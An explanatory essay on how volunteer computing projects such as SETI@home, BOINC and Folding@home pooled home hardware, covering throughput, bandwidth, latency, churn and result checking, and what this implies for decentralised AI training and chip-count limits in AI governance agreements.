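# Volunteer computing and GPU cryptocurrency mining as evidence about pooling dispersed hardware

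## What pooling dispersed hardware requires

Volunteer computing is scientific computing on devices that members of the public lend without pay. Cryptocurrency mining is the business of running machines to earn digital coins. The two activities have little in common, but each has drawn a very large amount of hardware, scattered across homes and warehouses, into a single network. They are therefore evidence about how far scattered machines can stand in for one big computer.

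The number of operations per second that a pool of machines can perform is a poor guide to what work it can do. In 2020 volunteers lent Folding@home, a project that simulates the movements of proteins, enough machines to pass an exaflop, or 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this was about five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer. Summit could still do work that Folding@home could not, such as running a weather model. The air over each patch of ground affects the patches next to it, so the processors simulating them have to exchange results at every step of simulated time. Folding@home's machines never exchanged results with each other. Each one fetched a piece of work from the project's servers and returned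 it anywhere from tens of minutes to a few days later.

### Speed, precision and memory

Most of the hardware at issue is graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. People use them for games, simulation, mining and AI. An accelerator is any chip built for such parallel calculation, including GPUs and chips used only for AI.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018), which describes the software behind most volunteer projects, abbreviates the two as "FLOPs" and "FLOPS", which are easy to confuse. It puts the peak speed of a 2018 home computer, GPU included, at over 3 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that has become the yardstick for AI hardware, reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s.

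That ratio of roughly 300 to one is loose because a chip's speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. AI chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a statement about AI computing power has to name the precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits.

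The kind of work affects speed even more than the precision does. According to TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year, LineShine in Shenzhen was the leading machine in June 2026 and was still first in the November list (TOP500, 2026). It scores 2.198 exaflop/s on the standard test, a large set of equations at 64-bit precision, and 7.92 exaflop/s on a version that permits lower precision. On a third test, which keeps the processors waiting for data from memory and from each other, it scores 0.022 exaflop/s, a hundredth of its standard score. If matched hardware in one building can lose 99 per cent of its speed when the task changes, the total for a scattered network should be treated with even more caution. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn against applying Folding@home's raw figure to AI largely for this reason, though they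 accept it as a rough sign of how much hardware a community can assemble.

Memory capacity is the amount of data a machine can keep ready for its processor. Meta's language model Llama 3 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so even a server with eight of them is too small. The average volunteer device in Anderson's count had 11.4 gigabytes of main memory. Lower precision helps, since 8-bit numbers need half the space. If the model still doesn't fit on one machine, the owner has to spread it over several, which must then constantly pass intermediate results to one another over the network.

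### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link carries per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its large models on a cluster in which every GPU had its own network link of 400 gigabits per second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). SpeedOf.Me (2026) found that a typical desktop connection in the first half of 2026 downloaded at 92 megabits per second and uploaded at 39. The upload speed matters more here because a machine in a shared job has to send results as well as receive them, and the data-centre link is about 10,000 times faster than the desktop upload. The median AT&T Fiber customer in the United States uploads at 321 megabits per second, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla's U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report*, but the data-centre link is still more than 1,000 times faster.

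Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message. SpeedOf.Me reports 35 milliseconds for desktop connections, while Zhao and colleagues measured 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds between machines in their cluster. The ratio is again roughly 10,000, though it could be off by a factor of two because home tests usually time the round trip. Money can buy more bandwidth, and clever software can reduce how much is needed, but latency can't fall below the time the signal takes to travel. Light in a glass fibre needs nearly 30 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic.

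### Loosely and tightly coupled workloads

How much these ratios matter depends on the workload. A loosely coupled workload splits into pieces that need little or no communication while they run. In a tightly coupled workload, the machines must exchange results often, so slow links delay all of them.

Suppose a job has 10,000 steps and one machine needs 1,000 seconds for each. Alone, it would finish in about 116 days. If 1,000 machines each take an equal part of every step, a step takes one second. If the parts never depend on each other, each machine can work through its 10,000 parts without waiting for the others, and the job takes 2.8 hours. In that case, it hardly matters how far apart the machines are.

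If every machine had to send 100 megabytes of results after each step, and receive as much from the others, before starting the next, a 400-gigabit-per-second link would complete the exchange in two thousandths of a second. A home connection with an upload speed of 39 megabits per second would take about 20.5 seconds, even if the download ran at the same time.

| Arrangement | One step | Whole job |
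|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1,000 seconds | 116 days |
| 1,000 machines, no exchange | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 machines, exchange after every step, data-centre links | 1.002 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 machines, exchange after every step, home links | 21.5 seconds | 60 hours |

The home machines now stand idle 95 per cent of the time, and a thousand of them do the work of fewer than fifty. Adding another thousand would barely help, because it would halve the calculating time but leave the exchange time unchanged, shortening each step from 21.5 seconds to 21. A network can therefore have more raw speed than any supercomputer and still fail at the work supercomputers do.

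The example understates the difficulties of using home machines in two ways. It assumes that they all have the same connection, whereas in practice they must all wait for the slowest. If a single participant uploads at 10 megabits per second, each exchange takes 80 seconds, and the other 999 machines wait. The example also ignores churn, the arrival and departure of machines during a project. If each owner switches off once a day on average, a machine leaves about every 86 seconds, or about every fourth step. Each departure stops the whole computation unless the software can continue without the missing machine, whereas in a project without exchange the organisers can simply send the lost piece of work to someone else. Latency matters little here because the steps are long. If a step took one millisecond, a delay of 35 milliseconds would by itself keep the machines idle 97 per cent of the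 time, whatever their bandwidth.

Ordinary neural-network training is tightly coupled. Each group of chips works out corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and all the groups combine their corrections before the next step. On DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs one step took about 20 seconds, exchange included. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) contains a calculation of the same exchange over home connections. With 671 billion parameters at 32 bits each and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending and receiving takes about 8 days per step, and the full training run about 5,000 years. (The sum also assumes that each participant could hold the model in memory, which no home computer can.)

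How much machines need to communicate during a computation depends on the method at least as much as on the problem. Zimmerman and colleagues recount that when Folding@home began in 2000, simulating the folding of even a small protein could take thousands of years on one computer. The work seemed unsuited to scattered home computers until researchers found algorithms that replaced the one long simulation with many short, independent ones. Each of these became a work unit, a piece that one machine can finish without contacting the others. Low-communication training attempts something similar for neural networks by having participants' machines work alone for many steps and then exchange compressed updates.

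Slow links between chips could also be used deliberately to restrict AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal to wire chips into small pods, with more than 400 gigabits per second inside a pod and perhaps 1 megabit per second to anything outside it, so that a large training run would take something like 100 times longer. The proposal does not rely on ordinary internet speeds being slow enough. Its 1-megabit limit is about a fortieth of an ordinary home upload speed, a margin meant to keep the limit effective even as training methods come to need less communication.

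### Four separate questions

Counting total chips or FLOP/s conflates four questions that can have different answers: whether the hardware exists, whether its owners will lend, rent or sell it, whether anyone can check the work it does, and whether it can serve one coordinated job.

The difficulty in pooling hardware is seldom that too little of it exists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in December 2025 that the world held about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware, of which the largest single data centre had less than 2 per cent. But much of the rest was in other large data centres, whose owners bought the chips for their own purposes.

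A project can use people's hardware only if the owners agree, and few have volunteered. Anderson counted more than 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops in 2018, but only about 700,000 devices active in volunteer computing. Payment seems to make owners more willing, since millions of GPUs mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum until September 2022, but somebody has to keep paying. A company that links its own sites doesn't need consent from other owners. Kryś and colleagues call training across distant sites under one coordinator "distributed", and call it "decentralised" when a community supplies the machines and nobody is in central control. A company doing distributed training on its own sites can trust its machines and lay dedicated fibre between them, so its success would be weak evidence of what strangers could do over home connections.

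A project that uses strangers' computers has to check their results. Anderson describes volunteer devices as anonymous and untrusted, and a wrong answer may come from a faulty chip as easily as from a cheating volunteer. The standard remedy is to give the same work to two unrelated computers, compare their answers, and use a third computer if they disagree. This at least halves the network's useful capacity, unless the project learns which machines are reliable and checks those only occasionally. Comparing answers can also be difficult because different processors round numbers differently. In many physical simulations, these tiny differences grow until results from two properly working machines no longer match. Other kinds of work, such as mining, are far easier to verify. A mining network can test a winning guess almost at once, so it never has to do the work twice.

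Observers differ on how much of an obstacle coupling, or getting the machines to serve one coordinated job, will remain. Anderson considered volunteer machines a poor fit for work with extreme memory needs or a very high ratio of communication to calculation. Seven years later Epoch AI named three added difficulties for training over the internet: low bandwidth, uneven and unreliable machines, and trust. It expected none of them to stop much larger runs, and its main doubt was how much hardware such projects could gather. If that is right, getting owners to contribute hardware is a harder constraint than the network connections between machines. This is a forecast, however, and the largest runs it could draw on used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models of the day.

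### Limits on each site and limits on the total

The answers matter for agreements that would restrain AI by counting chips. A per-site threshold limits the chips held in one place, while an aggregate threshold limits the total held across all places. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a per-site reporting threshold in the United States. It covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. (The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.) Such a rule does not cover smaller sites, however many there are, which is safe only as long as nobody can easily combine them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents,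 because a set of that size would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP above which the draft forbids training. A hundred such sets would need about a week if slow links did not reduce their performance. To address this, the drafters extended their definition to chips that work together over a network, but an inspector then has to find network connections as well as buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an aggregate threshold, so undetected chips can break an agreement once their combined computing power exceeds it. An aggregate limit works even if small holdings are easy to combine, but it requires finding them, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is the first part of enforcement to fail as the relevant facilities shrink. Their conclusion covers only AI accelerators, not the consumer GPUs that volunteers and miners used.

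## Volunteer computing from 1999 to 2019

### From SETI@home to BOINC

The first volunteer projects, in 1996 and 1997, searched for large prime numbers and worked on cryptography. SETI@home, which started in May 1999, brought the idea to a mass audience. Its software divided radio-telescope recordings among home computers, which searched them for possible signals from another civilisation. David Anderson recalls in *A brief history of BOINC* (2022) that the number of volunteers passed a million during about a year of press and television coverage that the team had not arranged. He co-founded SETI@home and wrote much of BOINC, so he has a stake in how they are judged, though he is often critical. By July 2006 nearly six million people had taken part at some time, according to Charlene Anderson's *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer* (2006), an article for the Planetary Society, which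 helped to launch the project.

Folding@home launched at Stanford in October 2000. Larson, Snow and colleagues (2009), in *Folding@Home and Genome@Home*, report that 40,000 people contributed in roughly the first twelve months. They also explain why many short simulations can replace one long one. A protein stays unfolded until a chance fluctuation carries it over an energy barrier. If the chance of this per unit of time is a constant k, the waiting time t follows the distribution k·exp(−kt), and the average wait is 1/k. With M independent simulations, the wait for the first one to fold follows Mk·exp(−Mkt), and the average falls to 1/(Mk). A thousand computers can therefore reach in about 10 days what would take one computer 30 years. This works because a protein that has been unfolded for a long time is no closer to folding than one whose simulation has just started. Where folding has several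 stages, the project restarts every simulation from the new state each time one of them completes a stage. The volunteers' machines still never contact each other, but the server has to collect results between rounds.

SETI@home's first program combined the networking code with the scientific code, so all the volunteers had to install a new version whenever the scientific code changed. In late 2001, Anderson began writing a system that kept the two separate and that any research group could use. This became BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing. Its first project, Predictor@home, opened in 2004 and worked on protein structure.

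*The Einstein@Home Search for Radio Pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 Discovery* (Allen, Knispel and colleagues, 2013) lists what a problem needs to suit volunteer computing, based on a project that searches telescope data for neutron stars. The machines must be able to work independently during the calculation. The program should use only about 100 megabytes of memory, save its progress often in a small file, and run reliably on several operating systems. It must also do a lot of calculation for each byte of data, because all the data comes from the project's own server. If 100,000 machines share a server link of 1 gigabit per second, each gets an average of 10 kilobits per second, far less than even a poor home connection could carry. The paper estimates that a program needing a megabyte per core per hour could keep at most 360,000 processor cores busy. The research must also appeal to the public,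 as it does in medicine, mathematics, climate and astronomy, according to the paper.

Researchers at Oxford adapted a full climate model, which had previously run only on supercomputers, to run on a Windows PC. The parts of an atmosphere all affect one another, so their project, Climateprediction.net, had each volunteer's machine run a complete simulation. The machines didn't have to exchange data during a simulation, but a single job took six months on some computers. That delay is acceptable to a scientist who wants many separate simulations, but not to a weather forecaster.

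### The life of a job

A BOINC job normally goes through six steps.

1. The volunteer installs a program called the client and chooses one or more projects. When the client runs short of work, it sends a request to a project's server with a description of the machine: its processors, memory, free disk space, and the fraction of the time it is available.
2. The server scans a list of waiting jobs, typically about a thousand, for ones that the machine can run and will probably finish by their deadlines. It also selects the version of the scientific program that should run fastest there.
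3. The client downloads the program and its input files, and checks a digital signature on the program. Anderson recommends that projects sign programs on a computer with no network connection, so that a hacker who breaks into the server still can't send harmful software to the volunteers.
4. The machine computes alone, normally at the lowest priority so that the owner's own programs come first. The program saves its state every few minutes, and can resume from there if the owner switches the computer off.
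5. The client uploads the results and reports the job as finished. If the deadline, often a few weeks away, passes without a report, the server creates another copy of the job for a different machine.
6. The server validates the result, hands it to the project's scientists and grants the volunteer credit, a score based on the amount of calculation.

Volunteers cared a great deal about credit, even though it has no cash value. They formed teams to compete for it, and those with a score on one project were reluctant to join another, where they would start from zero. Anderson's group responded by publishing a combined score across all projects.

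The server's workload did not seriously limit volunteer computing. Anderson reports that a single server machine could hand out hundreds of jobs per second, and jobs ideally last about an hour.

The BOINC client starts every exchange with the server, as a web browser does. This lets BOINC work behind home firewalls, which usually block incoming connections, but the server can't contact a machine when it needs one, and volunteers' machines can't contact each other. Several people wanted to go beyond these limits. Jaspal Subhlok at the University of Houston spent several years on Volpex, a design for using unreliable home computers of very different speeds to run programs whose parts exchange messages. His group ran one such program in a limited setting. Anderson, who worked with him, doubts that Volpex would have performed well in the real world, and no project adopted it.

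### Checking the results

BOINC's basic check is to run each job twice, on different volunteers' computers, with a third copy to settle any disagreement. If a project's calculation is stable, meaning that small differences stay small, the project can set a tolerance for rounding differences. Simulations of molecules are unstable, so Michela Taufer, who created Predictor@home, devised a different method for them. The server groups computers into equivalence classes by operating system and processor maker or, in a stricter version, by operating system and processor model. The first copy of a job can go to any machine, but every further copy must go to one in the same class, so correct results should match exactly. This restriction leaves fewer machines available for the second copy, and two near-identical computers are more likely to share a fault and so agree on a wrong answer.

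Comparing answers also fails to catch some cheats. Very few of the large numbers that a project tests for primality are prime, so a volunteer could return "not prime" every time without doing any work and usually collect the credit. Projects can prevent this by making the program also return some intermediate values, which nobody can guess without doing the calculation.

Under the basic check, if 2 per cent of pairs disagree, the average job needs about 2.02 copies, so 1,000 machines do the useful work of 495. BOINC's refinement, adaptive replication, recovers most of the lost capacity. The server counts how many results in a row from each machine have passed the check. Above a certain number, it duplicates only some of that machine's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. It keeps separate counts for different programs because some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their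 GPU.

Suppose a machine stays for 91 days and completes 14 one-hour jobs a day, or about 1,300 jobs in total. If the server duplicates the first 10 jobs and one in 20 after that, it duplicates about 75. The average job then needs 1.06 copies, so 1,000 machines do as much work as about 945 would without duplication. If the server instead duplicated one in 100 after the first 10, they would do the work of about 980.

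Because adaptive replication checks trusted machines only occasionally, one that develops a fault can return a run of bad results before anybody notices. If one result in 20 is checked, an average of 19 bad ones would get through first. Anderson nevertheless maintains that the method can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the science. Astronomers will look again at any promising signal, so a false alarm does little harm, but if a faulty computer misses a real signal, the error may never be discovered. Adaptive replication also needs short jobs, because a machine that takes six months over each climate simulation will probably leave the project before it has built up any record.

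### How long machines stay and how much they work

The best measurements of a volunteer pool come from Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, which analysed 331,785 computers that had completed work for SETI@home in the two weeks before 10 February 2006. The average machine stayed for 91 days. The true figure must be somewhat higher, because Anderson and Fedak could time only machines that had been inactive for a month, which excludes those still active, and because a volunteer who reset the software was counted as one departure and one arrival. With an average stay of 91 days, SETI@home needed about 3,600 new machines a day to keep its numbers steady. The actual arrival rate jumped after publicity events.

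Counting machines also overstates how dispersed the pool was, because almost 59 per cent of the computers belonged to people who had contributed more than one. Thirty-two volunteers had more than 100 each, and one had 2,987.

Anderson and Fedak then estimated how much of the hardware's speed the project could use. The table applies their average factors one after another.

| Step | Factor | Trillion FLOP/s left |
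|---|---|---|
| Measured speed of all the machines | | 535 |
| Time when BOINC is running | 0.81 | 433 |
| Time when the owner's settings allow it to work | 0.84 | 364 |
| Processor time that other programs leave free | 0.90 | 327 |
| Two copies of every job | 0.50 | 164 |
| Share of the machine's BOINC time that goes to SETI@home | 0.92 | 150 |

Duplicating every job caused the largest single loss, and adaptive replication could have removed most of it. The three factors for time multiply to 0.61, which agrees with the 60 per cent availability that Anderson gives for desktops in 2018 (phones are available about 40 per cent of the time). A volunteer's desktop therefore works for about 14 hours a day.

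Which 14 hours a computer works doesn't matter for independent jobs, but it matters a great deal for a tightly coupled job, which needs its computers working at the same time. If the machines' hours are unrelated, two given computers are both working only 36 per cent of the time, and ten given computers are all working 0.6 per cent of the time.

### The throughput in 2018

Anderson's paper of December 2018 reports that BOINC's active pool had about 700,000 devices, with 4 million processor cores and 560,000 GPUs, and an average throughput of 93 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of an exaflop). *Personal Volunteer Computing* (Lavoie, 2018) gives a much lower throughput for BOINC of 22.6 petaFLOP/s, from 858,000 computers belonging to 175,000 volunteers.

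A difference in scope may explain part of the discrepancy, since Anderson describes all volunteer computing and Lavoie only the projects that use BOINC. But then Anderson should have counted more devices than Lavoie, and he counted fewer. Other details in Anderson's paper fit the lower total better. He mentions about 30 projects and says that Einstein@Home, Rosetta@home and SETI@home, three of the best known, averaged about 1 petaFLOP/s each. The total could have reached 93 petaFLOP/s only if a few of the other projects were far larger. It seems safest to treat 93 petaFLOP/s as the top of a range.

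Both totals are probably based on credit. The BOINC website's code calculates petaFLOP/s by dividing the credit that all projects granted in a day by 200 million. The server grants credit for every copy of a job that passes the check, so a calculation done on two machines counts twice. If a project duplicates every job, its published throughput is at least double the rate at which it completes distinct work.

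### The potential and the shortfall

Anderson believed that the pool could be thousands of times more powerful. He multiplied 2 billion home computers by a peak speed of 3 trillion FLOP/s each to get 6,000 exaFLOP/s. He then allowed for desktops being available 60 per cent of the time and for 5 to 10 per cent of the people who learn about volunteer computing taking part. That leaves 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s, which he described as a near-term potential of "hundreds of ExaFLOPS". This is 1,900 to 3,900 times even the higher estimate of actual throughput, 93 petaFLOP/s.

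Most of the shortfall comes from the number of machines. Anderson's participation rate implies 100 to 200 million computers, but the actual number was 0.7 million, smaller by a factor of 140 to 290. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from how much computing each machine did.

Anderson's starting figure of 3 trillion FLOP/s per computer was too high. It is the peak speed of a new computer in 2018, but he applied it to every computer in the world, whatever its age. Even the volunteers' machines, which he describes as mostly modern and high-end, delivered an average of only 133 billion FLOP/s each, or 4 per cent of that peak. On Lavoie's numbers, the average was 26 billion, or less than 1 per cent. Switched-off machines explain only a small part of the shortfall. A chip reaches its peak speed only if a program keeps all of it busy, and Anderson notes that scientific programs use GPUs much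 less efficiently than CPUs.

Availability is the best-supported step in the argument, because two sets of figures, twelve years apart, agree on it. But both describe people who had already chosen to volunteer. Among the SETI@home users, 72 per cent had changed their settings to let the software run even while they were using the computer. Less enthusiastic recruits might offer less computer time.

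The participation rate has much weaker support. Anderson's source is David Toth, who described BOINC to three groups of students at Merrimack College, stressing the science to one group, competition to another and community to the third. The descriptions worked about equally well. Roughly 5 per cent of the students said they would definitely run BOINC, and 10 to 15 per cent said they might try it. These students were only stating their intentions, and installing the software takes more effort than answering a survey. The rate also applies only to people who have heard of volunteer computing, whereas Anderson's sum applies it to the owners of all 2 billion computers. About 0.035 per cent of those computers were actually active. Either very few people had heard of volunteer computing or far fewer than 5 per cent of those who had were taking part, and the available figures aren't enough to tell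 which.

The calculation also leaves out churn. If 5 per cent of the 2 billion machines, or 100 million, joined at some point over ten years and each stayed for 91 days, only about 2.5 million would be active at any one time. At the average output per machine in 2018, they would supply a third of an exaflop. Longer stays would raise this in proportion, but machines would have to stay for years to bring it near Anderson's estimate. Churn matters less in short, intense campaigns, such as Folding@home's surge in 2020, because nobody has to stay long.

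A pool of hundreds of exaFLOP/s would also have needed far more work, but hardly any new projects were starting. Under BOINC's original design, every research group had to run its own server, build a website and recruit volunteers, with no guarantee that anyone would join. Anderson came to see this as a basic mistake. In 2017 he launched Science United, where volunteers choose fields of science and the system divides their machines among projects, so that a new project can count on some computing power from the start, but the existing projects showed little interest.

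### Who paid, and why few people joined

Volunteer computing was cheap for the scientists. Anderson estimates that a project delivering 1 petaFLOP/s cost its research group about $100,000 a year, mainly for a few servers and part of an administrator's time. Getting the same speed from Amazon's cloud would have meant renting 20,000 machines at $0.24 an hour, or $42 million a year, 420 times as much. This ratio overstates the savings because the cloud price comes from a study published in 2010. Each rented machine runs at 50 billion FLOP/s, a sixtieth of the peak speed that Anderson gives for a home computer in 2018.

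The larger reservation is that the volunteers paid for nearly everything, including the computers, repairs, internet connections and electricity. Allen and colleagues estimated that Einstein@Home, running at 1 petaFLOP/s in 2013, used $3 million to $6 million of electricity a year. Adding that to the scientists' $100,000 shrinks the advantage over Anderson's cloud price from 420 times to between 7 and 14 times, before counting hardware. It isn't clear which method uses less energy overall. Data centres do more calculation per watt, but most also need air conditioning, while a home computer in a cold climate helps to heat the house.

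The electricity comes to $30 to $60 per year for each of the roughly 100,000 computers that contacted Einstein@Home each week. That is a modest donation, but the volunteer also has a hotter computer and a noisier fan, and may worry about security. Anderson had always assumed that most people would run BOINC if they knew about it. He now suspects that for many of them these annoyances outweigh the satisfaction of helping.

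Paying the volunteers did not solve the problem. Anderson estimates that a home computer's time has a market value of a dollar or two per month, less than the $2.50 to $5 its electricity would cost by Einstein@Home's figures. The company Charity Engine held occasional lotteries with a large prize instead of paying everyone a trivial sum. It and several other firms hoped to sell the computing power, but they found few customers willing to send private data to strangers' home computers.

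Volunteer computing depended more on publicity than on money. "Volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs," Anderson writes, and BOINC never attracted the attention SETI@home had in its first year. Deals with manufacturers did little to make up for this. Sony offered the software on new laptops for a time, adding about 40,000 computers, but promotions by Intel, HTC and Samsung produced no lasting growth. BOINC's software also drove people away. When SETI@home moved to BOINC, whose early interface resembled a spreadsheet, the number of volunteers fell from about 600,000 to 300,000. Anderson also suggests that rich and powerful companies disliked a free rival to cloud computing, but he offers little evidence beyond their failure to help. Folding@home, which kept its own simpler software, has held steady while BOINC has shrunk, so it is hard to blame the decline on volunteer computing as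 such.

In 2006, when about 0.1 per cent of the world's PCs took part in volunteer computing, Anderson and Fedak thought the share could grow ten or a hundred times. By 2018 the share had fallen by about two thirds. On 13 August 2026, BOINC had 130,853 active computers belonging to 25,314 volunteers. Anderson's history, last updated in April 2026, gives a lower count of 60,000 computers. SETI@home has stopped sending out work, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

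BOINC's throughput averaged 15.2 petaFLOP/s in August 2026. Compared with Lavoie's figures for 2018, the number of computers had fallen by 85 per cent but throughput by only a third, so the average machine was doing more than four times as much work.

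## Folding@home in 2020: how the exaflop was reached and counted

### The surge

Folding@home had been through one boom before the pandemic. In 2007 Sony put the software on its PlayStation 3, so owners could run it when they weren't playing. The console brought in 15 million users, according to IPS News' *Folding@Home had settled into a low-profile niche. Then came COVID-19*. It also helped the project pass 1 petaFLOP/s before any supercomputer did. Sony ended the arrangement in 2012. By January 2020 about 30,000 users remained, though they tended to have more powerful machines than earlier volunteers.

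The project then turned to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and asked the public for help. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports that more than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks after the project announced its first simulations. Zimmerman and colleagues give a total of over a million devices in less than three months. WashU's *Folding@home quickly pivots to fight COVID-19* describes a hundredfold increase in volunteers in about four months, and Strait (2020), in *Folding@home’s fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer*, gives a later total of more than 4 million computers.

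These totals appear to include everyone who had joined by then, including those who had stopped taking part. Far fewer machines were working at any one time. At the peak, 4.8 million processor cores were running simulations. That is roughly 600,000 computers, based on the average of 7.8 cores per computer on the project's list in late March.

Zimmerman and colleagues think that many people joined because it gave them something to do when they felt helpless. Two events that had little to do with the science also helped. SETI@home had announced that it would stop at the end of March, which left tens of thousands of volunteers looking for another project. On 13 March Nvidia called on gamers to donate their unused GPU power, and Greg Bowman, who leads Folding@home, told IPS News that this "helped a lot". Computer makers, shops, a games studio and Spain's football league also publicised the project,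 and publicity brought in volunteers much faster than it had for SETI@home in 1999.

Vijay Pande, who ran the project for its first 19 years, thought cryptocurrency had earlier drawn some hobbyists away from volunteer computing. He hoped they were beginning to see that they could choose between making a little money and having an effect on the world.

### More machines than the servers could use

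Many of the new volunteers' computers received no work. When the research team took questions from the public on Reddit in March, one of the two most common was why a volunteer's computer was idle, according to Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@Home* (2020). A moderator of the project's support forum acknowledged a shortage of work units and blamed a roughly twentyfold increase in demand. The moderator wrote that each time the project doubled its server capacity, the number of people trying to help quadrupled.

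Storing the results was part of the bottleneck. Bowman said the servers easily handled the first three- to fivefold increase in traffic, but at twenty times the normal level they had trouble writing the incoming data to disk. The project had only six servers at the time and stopped sending out work units until it could catch up. BOINC's servers had seldom limited its projects, but storing the output of a long simulation takes much more capacity than handing out a job.

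Folding@home couldn't simply buy more servers, because most of its research grants excluded spending on equipment. Companies including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Oracle, Cisco and VMware helped it expand, and others gave storage. The scientists' time was also limited, because experts had to prepare each protein for simulation and interpret the results, which a million home computers could not do. With the volunteers' help, however, results that had taken weeks or months now arrived in days.

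Folding@home's website showed a total of 1.5 exaFLOP/s while work units were still scarce. That total counted machines that had recently returned work, even if they were waiting for more, and the website didn't show how many were idle. The volunteer theshadow2754 was trying to interpret the total in *FAH Stats*, a thread on the project's forum.

### How short simulations become one model

A protein simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms in response, and repeats. At 4 femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second) per step, a millisecond of simulated time takes 250 billion steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. In an article by the Washington University School of Medicine, Bowman estimated that a fast laptop would need about 500 years to simulate a millisecond for an average-sized protein.

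Since 2000, Folding@home has avoided that wait by running many short simulations instead of one long one. It starts them from different shapes of the protein and then combines them in a Markov state model, a map of the shapes the protein takes and the probability of moving from each shape to the others.

1. They group similar shapes from all the simulations into n states.
2. They count C(i,j), the number of times that a simulation in state i was in state j one fixed interval later.
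3. They add 1/n to every count, so that no transition has a probability of exactly zero, and divide by the total for state i. This gives the transition probability T(i,j) = (C(i,j) + 1/n) / Σₖ(C(i,k) + 1/n).
4. They find the long-run share of time π that the protein spends in each state by solving πT = π.

Suppose a protein can be closed, half-open or open. In each interval, a closed protein has a 1 per cent chance of becoming half-open. A half-open one has a 50 per cent chance of closing and a 10 per cent chance of opening fully, and an open one has a 20 per cent chance of returning to half-open. A simulation that starts closed would take 610 intervals on average to reach the open state. But many simulations of only a few intervals each, with some starting from each state, are enough to estimate all these probabilities, even if none of them shows the protein going from closed to open. From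 these probabilities, we can calculate that the protein spends about 97.1 per cent of its time closed, 1.9 per cent half-open and 1 per cent open.

The method assumes that a protein's next move depends only on its present state. This assumption is more accurate when the states are narrow. Zimmerman and colleagues used 3,000 states for the Spike, the protein that the virus uses to attach to human cells, and between 2,500 and 10,000 for other proteins. The model also can't describe shapes that no simulation has reached, so the results depend heavily on where the simulations start.

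The researchers chose those by adaptive sampling. After each round of simulations, they built a Markov state model, ranked its states by how likely they were to lead to something useful, and started the next round from the best. For the Spike, they favoured more open shapes but left some room to explore unfamiliar ones. Each round had 22 simulations of 40 nanoseconds, and the SARS-CoV-2 Spike took 22 rounds, or 19.4 microseconds in total.

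The Spike rounds ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The project then sent a varied selection of the resulting shapes to volunteers, who ran about 1,100 microseconds of simulation, 57 times as much as the Azure rounds. This division was sensible because each round had to wait for the previous round's results. If home computers had taken three days over each round, 22 rounds would have lasted more than two months. The bulk of the simulation didn't need such frequent decisions, so it suited the volunteers' machines.

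### Counting to an exaflop

Nobody measured the exaflop directly. The volunteers were anonymous, their hardware varied, and they could switch it off whenever they liked. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore counted the GPUs and processor cores that took part during a three-day window and multiplied each count by an assumed speed. They used 3.53 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) for a GPU and 0.0127 for a processor core:

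- 280,000 GPUs × 3.53 = 988,400 teraFLOP/s
- 4.8 million cores × 0.0127 = 60,960 teraFLOP/s
- Total = 1,049,360 teraFLOP/s, or about 1.05 exaFLOP/s

The published figure is 1.01 exaFLOP/s, about 4 per cent lower, and rounding in the counts probably explains part of the difference. GPUs supplied 94 per cent of the total. Folding@home normally runs each work unit once, without the duplicate copies BOINC uses for checking, so the total does not need to be halved.

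The speed of 3.53 teraFLOP/s is in x86-equivalent FLOP/s, Folding@home's own unit, which counts how many operations an ordinary PC (x86) processor would need to do the GPU's work. An addition or multiplication counts as one operation on either chip. But Folding@home's FAQ page *FLOPS* counts an exponential or a square root as one operation on a GPU, and as 20 and 15 operations respectively on an x86 processor. If 6 per cent of a GPU's operations were exponentials and the rest were simple arithmetic, the x86 count would be 2.1 times the GPU's own count. Zimmerman and colleagues used almost exactly that ratio, since their native figure, which counts the operations as the GPU performs them, is 1.672 teraFLOP/s.

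With the native figure, the GPUs contribute 468,160 teraFLOP/s and the whole network 529,120 teraFLOP/s, or 0.53 exaFLOP/s. An exaflop usually refers to operations that the hardware actually performs, so on these assumptions Folding@home reached only about half of one. The x86 unit is still a reasonable way to compare a GPU with an ordinary processor on this kind of work.

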